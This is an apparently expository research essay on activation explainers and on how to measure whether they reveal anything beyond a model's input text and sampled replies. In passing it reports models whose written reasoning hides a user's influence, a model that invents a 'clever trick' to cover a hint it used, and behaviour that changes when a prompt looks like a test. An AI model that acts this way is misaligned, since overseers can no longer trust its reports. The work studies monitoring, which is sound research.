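# Separating genuine insight from output prediction in activation explainers

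## How activation explainers are built and trained

An activation explainer is a language model that takes another language model's internal numbers as input and describes them in words. People cannot interpret these numbers directly, and a model's written output does not always fully explain the computation that produced it. Reliable descriptions would therefore help people check what an AI system is doing. Most activation explainer methods date from 2024 or later.

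Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model processes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. An activation is the state of the vector at one token and one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. In the lowest layers, the list mostly reflects the token at that position. In higher layers, it also contains information from earlier tokens and what the model has computed about what should come next.

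The subject model is the model whose activations need explaining, and the explainer is the model that describes them. An activation's continuation is the text that comes after the point where researchers took the activation. This text is on-policy if the subject model generated it, but not if the model only read it, as with a web page. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read the chain of thought, but it can leave things out.

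### Injecting an activation into a second model

A prompt enters a language model as a row of vectors, one per token, but the vectors don't have to come from real tokens. A researcher can write a prompt containing a placeholder, run the explainer up to that placeholder, and insert a vector taken from elsewhere. The remaining layers then process that vector along with the words around it. If the surrounding words are a request for a description, the explainer's answer may describe the vector.

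Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, do this without any training. They use the subject model itself as the explainer, with a suitable prompt. This takes little compute, but the model doesn't normally receive vectors from its middle layers as input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained copy of the subject model produced nonsense when they replaced a word with a mid-to-late-layer activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that untrained models scored near chance on yes/no questions about activations, though they suspect that the prompt format was partly responsible.

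LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, adds training. The explainer receives activations and a question in plain English, and is fine-tuned to give the right answer. This requires questions with known answers, so the training data uses system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. In synthetic conversations, these instructions tell the assistant to, for example, act like a pirate or follow some constraint, and the explainer learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Some of the activations come from the system prompt itself. Others come only from the user's message, or from that message and the reply, so the explainer has to infer the instruction from its effect on later activations.

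### The activation oracle recipe

Karvonen and colleagues kept the LatentQA idea and trained on a wider range of data. They call the result an activation oracle, an explainer meant to answer any question about any activation, including questions unlike those in its training.

An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then a few question marks as placeholders, then the question. At the explainer's layer 1, the injected activation $\mathbf{a}$ joins the vector $\mathbf{x}$ already present at its placeholder, which gives a new vector:

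$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert}\,\mathbf{a}$$

The double bars mean a vector's length. The injected activation keeps its direction but is rescaled to the length of the vector it is added to. This puts activations from different layers on the same scale, but loses any information in their original lengths. LatentQA overwrote the placeholder. Karvonen and colleagues add to it instead, because overwriting made the activations grow excessively during training.

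The training set has about a million examples of three types. The first consists of the system-prompt questions from LatentQA. The second consists of yes/no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. For example, the subject model processes a film review or a factual statement, the researchers take activations from near the end of the text, and the oracle must answer whether the sentiment is positive or the statement is true. The third type needs no labels. The researchers take activations from a run of 1 to 20 tokens and train the oracle to produce the 1 to 20 tokens before or after it. Half of these passages are pretraining text and half are conversations. Since the target tokens never overlap with the tokens that supplied the activations, the oracle cannot succeed just by identifying the token at each position.

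Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and the rest of the oracle stays identical to the subject model. For Qwen3-8B, the whole process took the equivalent of 10 hours on one H100 chip.

Training an oracle to predict the surrounding text also helps it with other tasks. In one comparison on Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues kept the number of training examples at 400,000 but used 60% of them for text prediction, leaving far fewer labeled questions. The oracle still improved on most of their evaluations. In some of these, the answer appears nowhere in the input, such as a secret word that the subject model learned through fine-tuning.

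Still, every label in this mixture is a fact about text: what the system prompt contained, which class a passage belongs to, or which words stood next to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this a core limitation of supervised explainers, which can only be trained where researchers have some way to know what an activation encodes. In practice, researchers know the text and assume that the activation encodes it. The training also doesn't reward an oracle for saying that it doesn't know. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often guesses wrong and usually answers even when its confidence is low.

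### Passing the activation through a list of concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show what in the activation produced it. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by having an encoder reduce each activation to a few active concepts that people can inspect. A decoder then receives those concepts, but never the activation itself.

Training starts with a passage of web text, cut into three consecutive 16-token pieces: a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the prefix and the middle, and the researchers collect its layer-15 activations at the middle tokens. The prefix gives the model context, which indirectly shapes these activations.

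The encoder holds a dictionary of 32,768 directions in activation space. For each middle token it measures how strongly the activation $\mathbf{a}$ points along each direction, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then turns the survivors back into a vector the decoder can take in:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{W}_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

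Here $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{emb}}$ are learned. The selected concepts keep their scores, so the decoder receives both which concepts are present and how strongly. The decoder is another copy of the subject model with a LoRA adapter, and it takes the sixteen encoded vectors at its bottom layer, where word embeddings would normally go.

The decoder must then predict the suffix, one token at a time. Encoder and decoder train together to minimize

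$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p_{\mathcal{D}}\left(s^{(t)} \mid s^{(1:t-1)},\, \mathcal{E}(\mathbf{a}^{(1:16)})\right)$$

where $s^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th suffix token, $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the decoder's probability for it, and $\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{a}^{(1:16)})$ stands for the encoded middle activations. The loss is large when the decoder gave a low probability to the token that really came next. The decoder never receives the words of the prefix or the middle, so the concepts are its only source of information about them. Any concept that helps with the next few words lowers the loss, whether it captures a plan, a topic or simply the last word of the middle.

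Without intervention, many dictionary entries fall out of use. Nearly a third did so in a run of 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues then added a second loss term that nudges the directions of unused entries toward current activations, which kept over 90% of entries in use. A separate automated pipeline then wrote an English description of each entry, based on the passages that activate it most.

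After this pretraining, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. In one evaluation example, a system message gives the user's gender as "woman" and the user asks about brain fog. The decoder gets activations only from the user's message and must pick the gender the assistant assumes. The listed concepts can be oddly indirect. For a user whose system message mentioned male-pattern genetic predispositions, the relevant concepts included one described as the token "Jeff" and another as the name "Luis".

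On held-out attributes, decoders pretrained on 36 million tokens or more did about as well as a LatentQA explainer with access to the full activations. The bottleneck therefore reduces performance only slightly on this task. It had a larger effect on one elaborate jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful instructions), where removing it more than tripled the rate at which the decoder recognized the harmful request.

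### Three targets under one name

Huang and colleagues describe their aim as predicting model behavior from activations. The pretraining loss above has a slightly different target, because $s^{(t)}$ comes from a web page rather than from the subject model. Training an explainer on "continuations" can mean using the web text that actually follows, the text the subject model would write from that point (its rollouts), or the probabilities the subject model assigns to each possible next token.

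Suppose a passage breaks off where the subject model gives "tea" a probability of 60% and "coffee" 40%, and the web page continues with "coffee". Training on the web text teaches the explainer to predict "coffee", training on rollouts teaches it to predict "tea" about 60% of the time, and training on the distribution gives it both probabilities. If the subject model instead gave "tea" 99%, training on the web text would still reward the explainer for predicting "coffee". An explainer with good knowledge of its own might do this, and so predict the page better than the subject model.

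The gap may be small for an ordinary passage, since language models learn to predict this kind of text. Chat models add a complication because Huang and colleagues place each web passage inside a user's turn, so the suffix continues the user's message. The assistant's reply, which is what most people would mean by the model's behavior, would start only after that turn ended.

The predictive concept decoder and the text-prediction part of the activation oracle are both trained to predict existing text, not the subject model's own rollouts. Karvonen and colleagues list on-policy data among their ideas for future work. The labels in the concept decoder's fine-tuning stage do depend partly on the subject model's behavior, because the question data keeps only dialogues in which the subject model's answers to several questions all fit the same assumption about the user.

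Huang and colleagues did try the subject model's distribution as a target. In that variant the suffix is still web text, but at each position the decoder has to match the subject model's probabilities $p_{\mathcal{S}}$ instead of naming the token that followed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{16} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\mathcal{S}}(\cdot \mid s^{(1:t-1)}) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{D}}(\cdot \mid s^{(1:t-1)},\, \mathcal{E}(\mathbf{a}^{(1:16)}))\right)$$

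$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. (The printed formula omits the prefix and middle from what the subject model has read. This is presumably shorthand, because if the subject model had not read them, a decoder that starts as a copy of it could match it while ignoring the activations.) The researchers had expected this target to help, but the results were similar but slightly worse, and the concepts' interpretability scores leveled off earlier. That is some reason to prefer web text if the goal is a readable dictionary. Because the comparison scored the encoder's concepts and not the decoder's answers, it provides little evidence about which target makes those answers truer to the subject model.

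Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders use the activation itself as the training target instead of a continuation. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both models are first trained on summaries of the text leading up to the activation, then trained to bring the rebuilt vector close to the original.

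### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose the explainer in the brain-fog example correctly answers "female". It may have read an assumption that the subject model is making about its user. Or it may have recovered the gist of the system message from traces in the activations and then answered as any reader of that message would. A guess from the topic of the question would sometimes be right too, and so would a prediction of the reply, which anyone could get more easily by running the subject model. The training objectives reward all of these equally. Nobody can look up the correct explanation either, because nobody knows what thoughts an activation actually encodes, as Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, acknowledges in its introduction to natural language autoencoders. What would an explainer have to get right for its answer to count as evidence about the activation,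 beyond what the text before and after it already shows?

This question has become more pressing because the text on either side of an activation may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on nearer-term safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that monitoring methods that inspect activations directly are now more urgent. To help with this monitoring, an explainer must report what the chain of thought leaves out, and predicting text well does not show that it can.

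## What counts as insight beyond the text and the output

Information about a model is privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not by sending prompts and reading the replies (black-box access). *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) adapts this definition from the philosopher William Alston, who wrote in 1971 about knowledge of an agent's state that others cannot observe directly.

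Observers can have different amounts of black-box access to a model. One observer reads a single reply, another samples a thousand replies to the same prompt, and a third edits the prompt to see how the replies change. The third observer can easily learn some facts that the first cannot, so whether an explainer conveys privileged information depends on which observer it is compared with.

### Four sources of a correct answer

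Suppose a user writes, "What is 14 × 23? I think it's 322." Researchers take the activation at the last token before the reply and ask an explainer what the subject model is about to answer. The explainer writes "322", which is correct.

The explainer may have recovered the user's guess from the activation. This is text inversion, in which the explainer reconstructs the input and answers from that alone. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) points out that if a task can be solved this way, a correct answer doesn't show whether the explainer read anything beyond the input.

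An explainer is a capable language model with its own knowledge, so it may recover only the question from an activation and work out the answer itself. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* raises this concern about an activation taken partway through a calculation. If the explainer can infer the preceding tokens, it might do the calculation while writing its description, and nobody would know whether the activation contained the answer.

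The activation may instead already encode the subject model's reply. In that case, the explainer has predicted the output, and running the subject model would have given the same number.

Suppose the explainer writes that the subject model is copying the user's number without multiplying. If true, this is internal content that neither the prompt nor the reply states. Such content is the fourth possible source of a correct answer, and the one that makes explainers worth building. To establish it, we have to show that the claim is true of the subject model and that the explainer got it from the activation. Ruling out the other three sources isn't enough, because a made-up detail would also be missing from the prompt and the reply.

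### The argument that forecasting adds nothing

A skeptic could argue as follows:

1. Training scores the explainer on how well it predicts text.
2. The explainer that minimizes this loss is the one that forecasts the text best.
3. Anyone who can run the subject model can get the same forecast by sampling its outputs.
4. So the explainer adds nothing.

The second step follows from the form of the loss. Let $Y$ be the continuation and $Z$ whatever the explainer receives from the activation. The average loss then splits into two parts:

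$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\mathcal{D}}(Y \mid Z)\right] = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid Z)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{D}}(\cdot \mid Z)\right)\right]$$

$H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the continuation that remains after seeing $Z$. The other term is the gap between the explainer's forecast and the best forecast that $Z$ allows. Training an encoder lowers the first term by keeping whatever predicts the text, and training a decoder lowers the second. If the activation encodes a fact that doesn't help predict the text, that fact affects neither term.

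The skeptic has a stronger argument when the text comes from the web. The author of the web page never saw the activation, and the subject model computed it from the preceding words, so an ideal reader of those words could predict the rest of the page at least as well as an explainer that reads the activation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that predicting web text mostly requires knowing the prior text, and not much about what the model is thinking. They therefore tried training on text that the subject model had generated. This raised the oracle's score on their benchmark, where 0 means chance, from 0.244 to 0.274, which they call a modest effect.

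Still, forecasting well can require information that the text doesn't state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in a repeating cycle. Someone who starts watching partway through has to work out the current position in the cycle. The probabilities they assign to the three positions are their belief state.

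After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the 0 or the 1 of the cycle, depending on which of the two symbols was the random one. Both histories give a 50% chance of a 0 next, but they differ one step later, when a 0 is certain after "01" and has a 25% chance after "10". An observer who remembered only the next-symbol forecast could not tell the two histories apart.

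Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sources of this kind. They looked for a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. One source had 36 belief states, many of which gave identical next-symbol forecasts. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies the same framework to large language models.

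These distinctions may not survive to the end of the network. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some data, a next-token predictor can lack a belief state at the point where it computes its output, and that predicting several tokens at once doesn't fix this. In the 36-state experiment, the belief states were also missing from the final layer, and Shai and colleagues recovered them only by combining all the layers. An explainer that reads a single layer could therefore miss these distinctions.

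So the skeptic's second step is correct, but the best forecast may depend on reading a hidden state. This only partly answers the skeptic, because a belief state matters by changing what comes later. In the three-symbol example, anyone who sampled two symbols ahead would find the difference.

The third step is right about forecasts, at least for observers who can draw enough samples to find a behavior that occurs once in ten thousand replies. The bigger problem is that people often want to know why a model did something. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, read a script with a function called randomNum(max, min) and claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The real range is 2 to 11. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) saw this mistake in 26 of 30 samples, which shows how common it was but not what caused it. When they renamed the parameters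 "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 samples, which showed that the original names had misled the model.

A skeptic might cite this example, because editing the prompt was enough to find the cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a behavior. The agent predicted no better with an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

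Sampling also works less well when the output conceals something. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched its answer after the user expressed a preference. They tested on cases where its written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. That reasoning would mislead a reader, but comparing replies with and without the preference reveals the influence. Other causes are hard to isolate even by comparison. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that may have behaved differently because it classified the prompt as a possible test, without this appearing in its output. Editing the prompt to look less like a test usually changes other things too.

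Text prediction is only part of explainers' training. The training on questions may bring out information that text prediction taught them to extract. In one test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prime numbers near the ten-thousandth, after confirming that it couldn't answer without help, and gave it each answer in the user's message as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever mathematical trick, while their decoder often reported the secret shortcut. This shows that asking a model about itself can fail, but it is weaker evidence of insight, because the decoder received activations from the message that contained the hint, and anyone reading that message would have seen it.

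Bauer and colleagues generated training questions meant to avoid this weakness. They had another language model split the subject model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. The correct answers still come from what the subject model wrote next, so the oracle is still predicting output, but it now predicts the content of the reasoning instead of the exact words.

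### The case for predicting behavior

Some researchers are drawn to explainers mainly because of their link to prediction. Anyone can compare a prediction with what the model does, which gives researchers a nearly unlimited supply of training examples and a way to measure progress.

Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, turns this into a general program. He proposes that researchers choose a task that an AI assistant can't do well without learning something important about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the result of an intervention on the network or finding the neurons that switch a behavior on and off. Huang and colleagues, who include Steinhardt, summarize the principle as an assistant's "competence implies understanding". Researchers would then train the assistant on as much data as possible and make what it has learned readable, for instance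 by passing it through a short list of concepts. They wouldn't have to work out the network's structure by hand, and the assistant would improve with more data and computing power. In the limit, Steinhardt expects it to understand the subject model completely.

Their best evidence comes from a test in which the answer was not in the text. They took the activations from a message containing only "Hi.", added a vector representing a concept such as oceans, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. It named the concept much more often than the subject model did when asked directly. The decoder had never trained on altered activations, so learning to predict web text had given it an ability beyond that task.

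How much a decoder's success at a task shows that it understands the subject model depends on the task. A decoder that predicts a web page from activations alone must have learned something about how the model encodes what it has read, but not necessarily how the model reaches decisions. Predicting the effect of switching off a neuron fits Steinhardt's criterion better, because knowing the text and the usual output would often not be enough.

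Karvonen and colleagues defend checkable tasks for a different reason. Interpretability tools are most valuable where no other method can confirm their answers, but nobody can tell how reliable they are in those cases. If a tool does well on similar questions with known answers, there is some reason to trust it on the questions that can't be checked, while failure on the known cases is a bad sign for the harder ones.

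### Three hypothetical cases

A model writing a rhyming couplet might already represent the last word of the second line when it finishes the first. Sampling would show which words it ends on and how often, but not when it selected them, because a model that computed the rhyme only at the last moment could produce the same couplets. Sampling could also miss candidates that the model represented but didn't use. An explainer that names the final word early has predicted the output correctly, but it offers insight only if the word was present in the activation at that point. The explainer might instead have recovered the first line and worked out the rhyme itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a real case of such planning, but the general idea wasn't hard to guess. When Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior to two Claude models without giving the cause, one included planning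 ahead in its first three guesses in 8 of 10 attempts, and the other did so in all 10. An explainer would be useful here if it provided evidence that the guess is right.

In the second case, a model settles on option B before it starts its written reasoning, then writes several paragraphs that lead to B. If a hundred samples all reach B through different arguments, the reasoning may not affect the answer, or the question may be so easy that every sound argument leads to B. An observer could learn more by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error to see whether the answer changes. These experiments test whether the answer depends on the written steps. They don't directly show what the model represented before it wrote the first word. An explainer could show this, but "the model will answer B" would not be enough, since an explainer that solved the question itself would write the same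 thing. A useful explainer would have to distinguish questions on which the model has already settled from those on which it hasn't, even when the final answers are the same.

The third case is a belief that never affects any output. Suppose a model internally identifies the author of a passage, but no prompt could ever make this show in its replies. Sampling those replies would reveal nothing. Even perfect training to predict text wouldn't reward an explainer for reporting the belief, because it doesn't help predict any continuation the model writes. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations, might still find it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses that a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle reporting it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a linear probe can pick up information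 about a hint that three kinds of explainer fail to turn into usable text.

Something that influences nothing may not count as a belief, and it would pose little danger. A more realistic worry is a belief that has no effect now but would matter under a different prompt. Sampling could reveal it only if someone thought to try that prompt.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

An explainer is accurate when its answers match the labels in a test. Since those labels are usually facts about the text or the world, an explainer can be accurate without giving insight into the model. Li and colleagues found that on a common set of factual questions, a model that saw only the text matched or outperformed explainers that read activations.

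A test can also mark an explainer wrong for reading an activation correctly. If a subject model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an explainer that reads this belief correctly will answer "Sydney", and a test labeled with the true capital will count that as an error. Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs on which the subject model and the explainer would give different answers. If the explainer changes its answer after receiving the subject model's activations, that may indicate it is reading them. More training on questions doesn't necessarily help. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) argues that explainers that answer questions mix reading the activation with answering, which makes it hard to separate what the activation encodes from what the explainer already knew.

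Faithfulness is about the role a state plays in the subject model's computation. An explainer can correctly report that a model represents the user's preference, but it is unfaithful if it wrongly adds that this preference determined the answer. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee insight, because an explainer might only repeat a reason the model truthfully stated in its output.

One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows the difference between finding a concept and establishing its role. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but their decoder attributed the refusals to legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest active concepts mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as corroboration but acknowledge that the reason for a refusal is hard to test directly. Requests to rob a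 bank or forge a passport would probably activate legal concepts whatever the reason for refusing. The same description also covered full stops, so punctuation might have activated the concept.

The other example concerns the model's mistaken claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and concepts related to dates were active over 90% of the time. In this case there was also evidence about the cause, because a team that included four of the same researchers had found in 2024 that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake.

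## Measuring information gain over a baseline

An explainer's accuracy is hard to compare with that of someone who only reads the text, because the two may be right about different cases. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy $H(Y)$ of an unknown fact $Y$ measures uncertainty about it in bits. An explainer's information gain would then be the number of bits of uncertainty that its explanation removes for an observer who already has the baseline evidence, although taken literally, this measure gives every explainer a score of zero.

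### Why an activation adds nothing to the full text

Let $X$ be all the text that the subject model has read, and $A$ an activation that it computes from that text. With fixed weights $\theta$, the same text always produces the same activation, so $A = f_\theta(X)$. The information that $A$ adds about any fact $Y$, for someone who already has $X$, is

$$I(Y; A \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, A) = 0$$

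The two entropies are equal because $X$ already determines $A$. An explainer writes its explanation $Z$ from $A$, perhaps with some random sampling of its own, so $I(Y; Z \mid X) = 0$ too. This holds even for facts the text never mentions, such as whether the model has already chosen an answer, because anyone with the text, the weights and unlimited time could compute the activation.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to probes because a network's representation of a sentence can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that this kind of information is the wrong thing to measure. Assigning each sentence a unique arbitrary number would preserve as much information as a language model's representations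 do, but the numbers would be far less useful.

The derivation assumes that the observer knows the weights and can compute anything. Dropping either assumption allows a gain above zero.

Denamganaï, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, discusses the first assumption. An activation depends on the weights as well as the text, so it can reveal something about the weights to an observer who doesn't know them, such as a habit the model learned in fine-tuning. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested for this kind of information with twenty copies of a model, each fine-tuned to keep a different word secret. Every copy got the same prompts, so the prompt leaves all $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of uncertainty about the word, and a guess from the prompt alone is right one time in twenty. Four activation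 oracles named the word in 22% to 43% of their most likely answers. That is a gain over the prompt, but not necessarily over sampling, because the copies also learned to give hints about their word, and someone who read enough of those hints might guess it.

### Information that an observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops the second assumption. It gives the example of an intercepted message in code. In the standard theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a real reader can use only the decoded message.

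Their definition starts with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods available to the observer, such as all linear classifiers. Each method $f$ takes some evidence $x$ and gives a probability to every possible value of $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any method in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

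The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop in this loss when the observer receives $X$ instead of no evidence, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is the ordinary measure again. With a smaller set, computation can increase usable information, as decoding does.

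A subject model computes a great deal from a text, and an explanation might make some of the result easier to use. Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, which means abandoning a line of reasoning. An activation oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 for correctness when given activations from the last 50 tokens, and 1.26 when given only the final token's activation. The 50-token score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered the same question from the full text. The text contained everything that the activations did, but Qwen3-8B made less use of it. A stronger reader might do better from the text alone, so a claim of information gain is incomplete unless it specifies the reader.

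Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the evidence, so the evidence can't make predictions worse on average, though it can in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual examples, which is negative when a model would have predicted better without the input. A confident but false explanation can have this effect. In practice, researchers usually test explanations on one fixed language model instead of searching for the best possible observer. That model may rely on bad explanations, so even its average gain can be negative.

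### Giving the reader both sources

Pimentel and colleagues suggested measuring a representation $R$ against a reduced version of itself, $c(R)$, which might keep only the identity of a single word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) writes their gain as

$$\mathcal{G}(Y, R, c) = I(Y; R) - I(Y; c(R))$$

In practice, this means training one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtracting the baseline's score. Hewitt and colleagues show that the result can be negative even when the representation contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a baseline probe given only the word predicts part of speech well. Suppose a representation encodes the part of speech only where the word is used in an unusual way. A probe on that representation would score below the baseline.

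Their method, conditional probing, gives the baseline $B$ to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The first probe receives the baseline and the representation, and the second receives the baseline and a row of zeros. If performance is the negative of the prediction loss, the difference estimates the conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

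The two methods gave different results in ELMo, an early language model. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer that uses context and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers under subtraction was therefore information the word itself already provided.

Li and colleagues compared explainers with a reader model that saw only the text, an approach similar to the subtraction method. The explainers had no overall advantage, but the comparison did not show whether their explanations contained anything the reader missed. Testing that would require giving one reader both the text and the explanations. The baseline also has to include everything the subject model read. If researchers hide the system prompt from the reader but not from the subject model, an explainer can score a gain just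 by recovering the prompt.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every distinct word a random tag and training a second probe to predict the tags. No representation encodes random tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

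$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

High selectivity suggests that the representation made the real task easy. Researchers still use the measure, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a standard check on probes.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is to memorize each word's tag. This is a serious problem for explainers, because language models are good at memorizing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. It therefore had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, though the paper's other tests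 suggested the opposite ranking.

A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of thought would lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so position still predicted the labels. The real probes still had a higher AUC than the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

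### Gain over the text and the samples

For an explainer, the baseline should include the text $X$ and also $n$ replies, $S_1, \dots, S_n$, that the subject model gives to it. The information gain of an explanation $Z$ is then

$$G_n = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, S_{1:n}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, S_{1:n}, Z)$$

To estimate this on $N$ test cases, researchers can ask a reader for its probability $q$ of the true answer $y_i$, with and without the explanation:

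$$\hat{G}_n = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(y_i \mid x_i, s_i, z_i)}{q(y_i \mid x_i, s_i)}$$

Here $s_i$ stands for all the sampled replies in case $i$. If $Y$ is what the model will write the next time it gets the prompt, $G_n$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, which is the skeptic's point about sampling. The gain can stay above zero only if $Y$ is a fact that the replies don't determine.

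Here is an example with invented numbers. Every prompt contains a hint, and the question is whether the subject model relied on it. The true answer is yes in half of the cases. The replies never mention the hint, so someone who reads the text and the replies is right 50% of the time and has one full bit of uncertainty. An explainer answers the question correctly 80% of the time, and the reader gives its answers a probability of 80%. The remaining uncertainty is

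$$-0.8 \log_2 0.8 - 0.2 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

so the gain is about 0.28 bits.

Now suppose that the model admits relying on the hint in one out of ten replies when it did rely on it, and never claims to have relied on it when it didn't. A single admission then shows that the model relied on the hint. If it did, the chance of seeing no admission in $n$ replies is $0.9^n$, which is 35% after 10 replies and 0.5% after 50. If the explainer's mistakes are independent of which replies contain an admission, the gain falls as follows.

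| Replies read | Uncertainty without the explanation (bits) | Gain from the explanation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

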